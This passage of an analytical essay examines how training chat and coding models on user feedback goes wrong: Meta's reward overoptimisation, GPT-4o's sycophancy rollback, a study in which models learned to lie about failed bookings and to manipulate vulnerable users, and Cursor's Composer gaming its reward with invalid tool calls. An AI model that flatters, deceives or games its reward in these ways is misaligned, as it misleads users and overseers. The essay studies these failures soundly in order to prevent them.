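| 15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

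Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, but on internal traffic the reward model scored version 11 higher. In the A/B test, breadth didn't change. Depth, which had risen 18% with version 11, fell by 2.9%, barely more than the margin of error.

Meta concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model couldn't score reliably. Training had fitted the model too closely to the user conversations used to build the reward model, and the improvement didn't carry over to other conversations. OpenAI had deliberately produced the same overoptimisation in its summarisers, but Meta produced it by accident in a product.

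Meta's two reward models can detect more than the two Anthropic trained on halves of a single dataset, because Meta trained each of its models on conversations of a different kind, held by a different group of people.

The team then decided to keep the reward-model win rate below 65%, with a target of about 60%, and to treat a large gap between the user and internal figures as a warning. Meta says that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and that the return to positive results validated it, but its own table gives version 14 a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic. That version had the largest breadth lift of all, and version 11 had succeeded earlier with a win rate of 66.5%.

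The gap between the two reward models is a more promising signal. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. One failure is not enough to establish how large a gap is dangerous, but the team can calculate the gap before any user sees the model. A team that finds a gap as large as version 12's could have annotators compare a few hundred answers on which the two reward models disagree.

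### Why user reactions stayed out of reinforcement learning

Thumbs-ups and other reactions from millions of users cost nothing extra to collect, which is an advantage over paid annotation. In a small study, Meta found that its predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversation largely matched its preference reward model on which versions were better. Meta still decided not to optimise these predictions directly, because it had found four biases in the reactions.

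Users often react only when they get what they wanted. If a user asks for a story and the model first asks which genre they like, they will probably answer without rating the question, then give the finished story a thumbs-up. A reward model trained on such reactions learns to score clarifying questions low and to favour long answers based on guesses about what the user wants.

Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations, where people thank each other and say goodnight. The reward model can wrongly treat these pleasantries as the cause of a user's satisfaction and score flattery highly. Meta compares this with the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

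The proportion of positive reactions also varies with the kind of conversation. If image requests usually get a thumbs-up and romantic role-play often doesn't, a reward model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising image requests. It might then give almost the same score to two very different answers to the same role-play prompt, so the scores wouldn't help in choosing between them.

The last bias comes from the user's mood earlier in the conversation, which can lead a delighted user to approve of a mediocre answer or an irritated user to reject a good one. Meta's reward models gave too much weight to that earlier mood and too little to the quality of the latest answer.

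After version 12, the team used predicted reactions only as an extra score for ranking candidates in rejection sampling. This offers some protection because ranking can only select answers that a model has already written, while reinforcement learning can gradually make a strange answer common if it scores well. However, later models learn from the selected answers and may then write more extreme candidates for the next round.

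Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, compared selection and reinforcement learning more directly. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 user behaviours, including expressions of insight, complaints and returning on a later day. They combined the predictions in a weighted sum, which they first used only to choose among candidate answers. In conversations with simulated users, the predicted chance of a user returning rose steadily as the number of candidates grew from 2 to 64.

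When the team used the same reward for reinforcement learning with GRPO, the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. Users agreed less and disengaged more, although the reward was meant to encourage the opposite. This result supports Meta's caution, but it comes from a single training run. Training without reinforcement learning can also fail, as one of the offline methods that Zhu and colleagues tested produced a model that kept repeating a filler word.

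*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates to a chat model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. With only ten updates, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. The correlation also doesn't show how well the score would predict Love reactions once a model is trained to raise it. The paper recommends combining the score with checks on helpfulness, facts and safety, because used alone it would mainly favour a positive tone.

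### The emojis in the prompts

An unwanted habit can also grow even when the reward model doesn't encourage it. To test this, Meta removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could no longer raise an answer's score. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

Meta attributes the rise to the conversations used as prompts. Language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, and earlier turns in these prompts contained emojis. Those turns include messages from previous versions of the model, so one version's style can carry over into the training prompts of the next. The team responded by cleaning the prompts as well as the training answers, and by tracking which stylistic features were more common in high-scoring answers.

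The experiment rules out a direct reward for emojis, but the reward model might still have given higher scores to something that tends to accompany them, such as breathless enthusiasm. Meta doesn't describe a second run with the emojis removed from the earlier turns, which would have tested its explanation directly.

Its account of emojis in the finished models is also confusing. It describes spikes in versions 11 and 12 that the team then corrected with new guidelines and data. But in the published figures, 16% and 17% of those versions' answers contain emojis, compared with 28% for version 1, and there are no figures for versions 13 to 15. Different sets of prompts might explain why the reported spikes are lower than the version 1 figure, but readers can't confirm the correction from these numbers.

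### How much the models improved

Meta reports in its summary that seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased engagement, but that count includes results too small to distinguish from chance. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) clearly raised both breadth and depth, version 9 clearly raised only breadth, and version 15 clearly raised only depth. Version 8 had no clear effect on either. This is still a good record for live tests, and random assignment makes it much better evidence than growth in the number of users would be.

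Some of the gains came from new features. Version 9 introduced images on request, which increased breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version and accounted for nearly all of version 9's lift. In version 10, the model began offering images unprompted, which Meta calls the main reason for that version's gain. Overall engagement rose strongly in the nine months after launch, though Meta acknowledges that model updates weren't the only cause.

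In human comparisons before launch, annotators preferred each of versions 2 through 7 to its predecessor between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. Over the same period, the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 38.5% to 46.2%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the step-by-step results imply that version 7 would beat version 2 about 56% of the time, and the results against GPT-4o imply about 58%. The overall improvement is therefore believable, even though each small gain might have been luck. Meta's table of results gives no human win rates for the versions after launch, when Meta relied on reward models and A/B tests instead.

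Other claims need qualification. Meta reports that the share of answers that broke character instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, but on a broader set of conversations it fell only from about 27% to 16%. A language model judged the answers in both cases. On a standard test of instruction following, the score rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, still slightly below the 87.5% of the Llama model Meta had started from. Meta also writes that needless refusals in user traffic fell below 5%, but its table gives 20.4% for the last version.

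### Engagement and users' welfare

Even if every figure were right, the A/B tests would show only that people used the product more, not whether they enjoyed the conversation or were lonely and found it hard to stop. The safety checks cover harmful content and refusals, but Meta doesn't report measuring users' well-being.

Critics object to this kind of target. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on immediate approval, reinforced by A/B tests of engagement, teaches models to please people when they may need to hear something unwelcome. They want developers to offer at least one optional mode that aims for users' long-term well-being. Their argument concerns the industry in general. More specifically, one of the experts in Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* says that time spent with an AI companion is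 probably a key sign of unhealthy use. If so, a rise in Meta's depth measure could indicate unhealthy use as easily as success.

EPIC, an American privacy group, accuses Meta of deliberately putting engagement first. It cites a Meta chatbot that started a romantic conversation, claimed to be human and gave the user a false address. Meta's account of CharacterFlywheel describes automatic safety filters, human review and attempts to provoke bad behaviour before each release. EPIC's example suggests such precautions can fail, although it doesn't show that training for engagement caused the failure.

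The evidence on welfare is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that heavier early use predicted heavier later use, which was associated with lower well-being. The indirect associations were small (−0.02 to −0.03), and people who were becoming unhappier for other reasons may have turned to chatbots more. Zhu and colleagues, however, cite evidence that heavier users of Ash improved more on a depression questionnaire. This is also only an association, and Ash is designed for mental health support.

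In their simulations, selecting answers that led users to write longer messages also made the simulated users express more distress and dwell on their problems. Selecting answers that users would agree with raised the predicted chance that they would return, but they wrote less about themselves. A developer who measured only message length or predicted returns would see these results as progress and miss the other effects.

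Meta later announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). In January 2026, it paused teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it developed a version limited to topics such as education and sport (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). These measures limit who can use the characters but don't change what the adult models are trained to maximise.

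Meta could investigate that question with the A/B tests it already runs. It could ask a random sample of users in both groups about their loneliness, sleep and time with friends, ideally several months after the change. With about 6,300 replies per group, a survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one-twentieth of a standard deviation. The groups would need to keep their different models until the survey, and Meta would have to include people who had stopped using the product, since they could be the ones the product had harmed or helped most.

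## User ratings in GPT-4o's reward, April 2025

Meta kept its predictions of user reactions out of reinforcement learning for its social characters. In April 2025 OpenAI, by contrast, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear even when it was inaccurate or against their interests.

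Some of the results were silly, and others were worrying. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe". ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT told this user that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

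### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, combines the promising ones into a single model and evaluates that model before launch. The reward combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

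Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and an A/B test with a small share of its users. Experienced staff also talked to the model to judge how it felt to use. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, of several candidates in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one later known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some experienced staff felt its behaviour was slightly off. No launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

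Complaints began almost at once. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI said the update added a reward based on user ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. The company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

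An ablation, which repeats the training update with one change left out, would have tested this explanation. If the model became much less sycophantic without the ratings, they would be the main cause. OpenAI published no such run and didn't disclose the weights in its reward. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that teams at OpenAI found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. These accounts make the ratings the most likely cause, but neither includes the evidence behind that conclusion.

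The ratings reward introduced in April probably wasn't the only cause of the sycophancy, because the model OpenAI went back to was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version, known internally as GG, which OpenAI had just restored. The company kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding. OpenAI's shorter account also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of training, so the company may have used them in some other way for earlier versions.

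The system prompt may have contributed too. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted this prompt, with an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone. The claim comes from outside OpenAI, and models sometimes invent text when people ask for their instructions. OpenAI says that changing the prompt removed much of the harm, but a new prompt could have restrained the behaviour even if the old one hadn't caused it.

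### How approval can outweigh a better signal

User ratings do contain useful information. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out. But a signal that is useful alone can do harm in a composite reward if it takes influence away from a better one. Suppose that a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the reward is

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × approval score

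where w is the share of the reward that depends on approval. A candid answer that points out the plan's flaws scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer's total is 1 − 0.8w and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3w, so the flattering answer wins once w exceeds 4/11, or about 0.36. The primary signal still favours candour by 0.4 points, but it no longer decides the result.

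Flattery becomes more common well before that point. The last column of the table uses the formula for the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, assuming β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often.

| Weight on approval (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 14% |
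| 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.705 | 46% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 82% |

In the same example, two changes can each look harmless alone but cause a problem together. Raising w to 0.35 still leaves the candid answer scoring slightly higher. If better memory then lets the model tailor its praise to the user, and the flattering answer's approval rises from 0.9 to 1.0, the flattering answer scores 0.74, above the candid answer's 0.72. With no weight on approval, the same memory change would not affect the reward. A team that tested only which answer scored higher would pass both changes separately and see the problem only in the combined model.

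These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's reward may have had another form. If it had kept the primary signal at full weight and added w times the approval score, the flattering answer would win only if w were above 4/7 (about 0.57). A smaller positive w would still reduce the candid answer's lead.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict ratings of single answers, since users don't usually compare two. He argues that reinforcement learning given several rewards will always optimise the simplest one. "Always" is too strong, because the weights on the rewards also matter, but a model surely learns to add praise more easily than to find the flaw in a business plan. He also quotes John Schulman, one of the researchers who measured reward overoptimisation at OpenAI, who thinks that sycophancy probably arises when the same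 person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users who give thumbs ratings are always judging answers to their own prompts. A paid labeller who reads a stranger's business plan has less reason to resent criticism of it.

### The same trade-off with real weights

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a Meta experiment that tested the effect of rewarding a model for predicted "Love" reactions at known weights. Users give a Love reaction by pressing on an answer and choosing a heart. The experiment compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and the weight on predicted Love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

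In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, Love reactions rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The reward models' helpfulness scores fell more at the higher weight, and their safety scores fell by similar amounts at both weights. The paper's introduction nevertheless says that the method maintained helpfulness and safety. Only about 0.1% of Meta's chatbot messages received a Love reaction, so a 28% increase is about three more reactions per 10,000 messages. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Training too hard on Love reactions also taught the model to close with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often gave these reactions at the end of pleasant conversations.

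The Love predictor also sometimes scored justified refusals low, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Meta tried to filter such cases out of the training data with a simple safety classifier, but this barely helped, so it relied on the separate safety reward. Meta also applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so its weights don't work exactly like w in the example above. The effect still has the same direction as in the example, and Meta observed it in a randomised test with real users.

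Meta chose Love reactions partly because they predicted whether people would return. A 10-point rise in the share of Love reactions on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. A developer who also judges the trained model by return visits is therefore likely to miss the signal's faults.

### A few experts' doubts against good numbers

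OpenAI later said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", when everything it had measured looked good. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model responded well, and it now considers that decision wrong.

The sources disagree about how specific the testers' doubts were. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI had a finding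 of sycophancy before launch and treated it as a matter of taste.

Even a vague doubt from expert testers deserved more weight than the favourable A/B results suggested. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery, so a good result was likely even if the model had only become more flattering. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one update in ten is harmfully sycophantic, and that sycophantic updates do well in the A/B test 90% of the time and sound ones 70% of the time. A good A/B result then raises the probability that an update is sycophantic slightly, from 10% to 12.5%. If expert testers object to 60% of sycophantic updates and 15% of sound ones, their objection raises that probability to 36%.

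At 36%, launching is worthwhile only if a bad launch would do less than about 1.75 times as much harm as needlessly holding back a good update. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, some of whom relied on it for very personal advice, so a bad launch was probably much more harmful than a delay of a week or two.

The calculation depends on how often the testers raise false alarms. Lambert notes that new models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of other signals to consider. If testers objected to 60% of sound models too, their objections would carry no information. A developer can measure the false-alarm rate by recording each tester's verdict before every launch and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

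OpenAI could also have tested the doubt by collecting 200 prompts in which users described weak plans or false beliefs, having people read the old and new models' answers without knowing which was which, and counting the answers that gave undeserved praise. If the rate had risen from 10% with the old model to 25% with the new one, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would have been roughly 8 to 22 percentage points. This test would have taken far less work than training the model, but framing the choice as launching or withholding left it out.

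### OpenAI's promises and what followed

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. On 2 May it said it would also treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

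Outsiders found it hard to check any of this at first. Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company scored GPT-5's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This corrects the kind of dilution shown in the example above. Suppose that, at w = 0.4, a separate signal subtracts 0.1 times the sycophancy score, which is 0.1 for the candid answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. The totals become 0.67 and 0.64, so the candid answer again scores higher.

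On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI may have used the same kind of grader for the reward and the test, a weakness that its automated results for rule-based rewards also had. The system card doesn't report how well the scores matched people's judgements.

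The later record is less complete. OpenAI published new evaluation sets with an October 2025 update that drew on mental health experts' advice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, has no section on sycophancy. It does report that 96.3% of the model's messages complied with policy in a test of emotional reliance, compared with 99.5% for its predecessor. OpenAI said this drop was not statistically significant and that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses.

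About four weeks later the company replaced that model. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes research lead Michelle Pokras, who listed sycophancy among the improvements in the new version. OpenAI therefore seems to have still measured sycophancy and to have announced a minor update, as promised. But it had not published a sycophancy figure for the original version, so nobody outside the company could tell how sycophantic that version was or whether the problem should have delayed its launch.

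Users did get a choice of personalities, including "candid" and "friendly". It's less clear that long-term satisfaction became the goal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a target of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. That target keeps up the pressure that favoured HH, though it doesn't show what the training reward contains.

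### Harm that averages hide

OpenAI's A/B test averaged results over many users. A simulation published five months before the update suggests that training on user approval can seriously harm a few people while barely changing an average. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to win approval from simulated users, whose messages and ratings came from other language models. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and so suits thumbs ratings. They repeated the conversations, ratings and training until approval stopped rising.

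The experiments used four settings, built from about 128,000 opening situations. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use, and approved when it encouraged them to give in. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. In the third, users asked political questions, and in the fourth, they asked for advice on whether to try something harmful.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the therapy users, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, agree with extreme political views, and leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters became more harmful in the same way.

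Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy users so that only 2% approved of harmful encouragement. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this small group and gave appropriate advice to the rest. This happened even when the researchers removed the direct statement that these users were gullible, so other cues were enough for the model to distinguish them.

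Such targeting is hard to find by sampling. A check of 100 random conversations would include two of these users on average and none 13% of the time. Standard sycophancy and toxicity tests showed no difference between this model and the original. Memory of past conversations could supply similar cues in a real product, though OpenAI has reported no evidence that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people.

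The safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harm, but it made the model look safer by raising its scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o mini to filter out harmful conversations before training often improved behaviour, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

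Williams and colleagues designed the simulated ratings to reward harmful answers, so the results don't show how many real people would rate answers this way. They concede that the setting with harmful choices was unrealistic in this respect. Approval was also the only reward, whereas GPT-4o had a primary reward signal that counteracted the effect of user approval. The experiment is better evidence about evaluation. If harm is confined to a recognisable minority of users, a developer has to test on conversations with that minority, because a general test will probably miss the harm.

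### Cursor's coding models

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains models on live user responses far more often than OpenAI or Meta has described doing. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a single key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

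0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so the model does best by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is lower than that. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and other details.

Each update's calculation assumes that the suggestions came from the current model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh on-policy data every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed fewer bad ones. A model that had learned to flatter users would be unlikely to produce this pattern, although users can also accept code with a mistake they haven't noticed.

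Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours, after checking each one against a set of tests. In A/B testing, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so readers can't tell how reliable these small gains are.

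Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. It calls tools to read files or run commands, and the training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call. On tasks where the model would probably fail, an invalid call avoided the penalty for a bad answer. Training made real attempts at these tasks less likely but didn't discourage invalid calls, so invalid calls made up a growing share of the model's responses. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

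Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A zero reward for silence makes sense for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, but someone who has asked Composer for a change is still waiting for it. The team noticed the problem because it tracked how often Composer made edits, and it changed the reward to stop the decline in edits. Meta had found the opposite bias in chat, where users' reactions made clarifying questions look worse than they were.

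Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users are trying to get work done and will object. This is plausible for code, which a programmer can run and will often delete if it fails. GPT-4o's users had less to check a flattering answer against, and in OpenAI's A/B test they preferred the model that flattered them. Cursor's users may also miss some faults, such as a security hole in code that runs correctly, and the edit would count as a success for as long as it stayed in the code.

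## Clinicians' judgements in ChatGPT's training

For conversations about health and mental distress, OpenAI turned to doctors and psychologists rather than users to judge answers. A user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. A training run produces far more answers than clinicians could read, so OpenAI had to put their judgement into a written standard that a model could apply. Developers can use such a standard to train a model as well as to grade it.

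### How HealthBench awards points

OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a user's message for the model to answer. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, 262 physicians helped define the criteria, write the rubrics and check the automated grading. They came from 26 specialties and had practised in 60 countries. According to TechRound, there are 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation, and each either adds up to 10 points or carries a penalty.

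Every conversation has its own rubric, whereas DeepMind's rule-violation classifier for Sparrow applied one list of rules to all conversations. GPT-4.1 reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is then

score = (points earned − penalties) / (sum of all the positive points)

In an invented case, a user writes that their 68-year-old father has felt pressure in his chest since shovelling snow 20 minutes ago. The model's reply is "This could be a heart attack. He should rest, and if the pressure hasn't gone in half an hour, call an ambulance."

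| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 10 | No | 0 |
| Says that this could be a heart attack | 6 | Yes | 6 |
| Says that he shouldn't drive himself to hospital | 4 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The answer earns 1 of 23 possible points, a score of 0.04. But a careless grader might notice the words "call an ambulance" and also award the first 10 points, which would raise the score to 0.48.

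OpenAI checked for such mistakes by comparing the grader with doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as closely as doctors agreed with each other. This is less reassuring for a training reward than for a test, because a single grader tends to repeat its mistakes, while doctors' mistakes vary from person to person. A model in training can learn to exploit the repeated mistakes.

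GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model, o3, also scored higher than answers written by doctors. But GPT-4.1 graded the answers, including its own, and a busy doctor's short reply may meet few of ten criteria even if its advice is right. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor for clinicians' own questions, has 525 cases. Its scoring adjusts for length because length can influence automated grading, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains.

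*GAPS* (2025) raises a different objection, that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted criteria by hand without explaining why some mattered more than others. *GAPS* derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines, which makes a rubric easier to defend, although guidelines probably give less help with how to talk to a frightened person.

### The update of 3 October 2025

OpenAI used clinicians more directly in an update to GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model. The update concerned psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance, in which a user shows signs of attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes five steps:

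1. Define the problem by mapping the types of potential harm.
2. Begin to measure it through evaluations, real conversations and user research.
3. Have outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions and policies.
4. Reduce the risk by training the model further and changing the product.
5. Measure again, and repeat where necessary.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network of nearly 300 clinicians took part. Some wrote ideal answers to prompts about mental health. Others analysed the models' answers, rated their safety or gave general advice.

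OpenAI built detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and set out ideal and undesired answers. It used them to train the model and to track its performance, but it doesn't say how much of the training used example answers and how much used a reward.

In one published example of the intended behaviour, a user says that aircraft are targeting them and inserting thoughts into their mind. The new model acknowledges the fear, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers a calming exercise and suggests people who could help. In April, GPT-4o had praised a user who described something similar.

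OpenAI published three kinds of result. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an automated grader compared it with the GPT-5 version of 15 August, and OpenAI estimated the change in real traffic since that version.

| Type of conversation | Undesired answers, clinicians' ratings | Answers that comply, automated | Non-compliant answers, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% fewer (n = 677) | 27% → 92% | 65% fewer |
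| Self-harm and suicide | 52% fewer (n = 630) | 77% → 91% | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer (n = 507) | 50% → 97% | about 80% fewer |

### Why the three columns don't match

The clinicians' column gives the relative fall in bad answers, while the automated column gives the share of good ones. Expressed as falls in bad answers, the automated results are 89%, 61% and 94%, each larger than the clinicians' figure in the same row. Self-harm shows the smallest improvement in the automated tests but the largest in the clinicians' judgements.

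The different starting points could explain this. If the August GPT-5 already handled self-harm much better than GPT-4o, the October model would have had less room to improve on it. OpenAI published no clinicians' ratings of the August version, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. This is a sensible way to find room for improvement, but it makes the older models look worse than they would on equally hard cases chosen another way. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already used, failures fell by 44% and 47%, compared with 61% on the new self-harm test.

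Disagreement among clinicians also makes improvements look smaller, as it did among Meta's annotators. Pairs of clinicians gave the same verdict on 71% to 77% of answers. Suppose that each clinician departs from the profession's consensus with probability e, independently of the others. Two of them then agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

which gives 71% when e is about 18% and 77% when e is about 13%. Even if every answer were ideal by the consensus view, a single clinician would reject between 13% and 18% of them. No model could score 97% with such raters, however good its answers.

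Suppose the true rate of bad answers falls from 60% to 10%, a reduction of 83%. A clinician who misjudges 15% of both good and bad answers (e = 15%) would record a fall from 57% to 22%, a reduction of only 61%. So the clinicians' lower figures don't prove that the automated grader was too generous.

Relative figures also don't show how common the bad answers were. A 39% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 30.5% or from 10% to 6.1%. If the 677 answers in the first row came equally from the two models, the first fall would be clearly statistically significant, while the second would not quite be. OpenAI didn't publish the actual rates, but the higher ones are more likely because it chose difficult conversations.

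Another weakness of the traffic estimates is that the messages they count are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector found 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged one in a thousand others, then in a million messages it would find 90 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 8% of the flagged messages would be relevant. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. Its estimate for self-harm also covers a period in which it introduced other safeguards, so the new training may not account for all of the improvement.

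### When the taxonomy is also the answer key

The taxonomies guided both training and automated grading. This lets a developer turn a clinician's objection into a written instruction, train the model on it and check whether the model follows it. But a mistake in the taxonomy will affect the model and its test in the same way.

Suppose a guide to delusions tells the model to recommend professional help but omits asking whether the user is in immediate danger. The ideal answers would leave out the question, the model would learn to leave it out, and the grader would give full marks. The compliance rate could reach 97% without anyone noticing the omission. Rising scores would show that the model had learned the guide, but not whether the guide was right.

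The clinicians' ratings are the best protection against this, as long as the raters can object to things that aren't in the guide. It would also help if the raters hadn't helped write the guide. OpenAI says each clinician did one or more of the listed tasks, so some may have written ideal answers and later rated a model trained on them. It doesn't say whether the raters knew which model wrote each answer.

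A cheap extra test would be to have new clinicians and the automated grader judge the same few hundred answers. OpenAI ran this kind of check for HealthBench but has not published one for the October tests. Answers that the grader passed but most clinicians rejected would show where the taxonomy needed revision.

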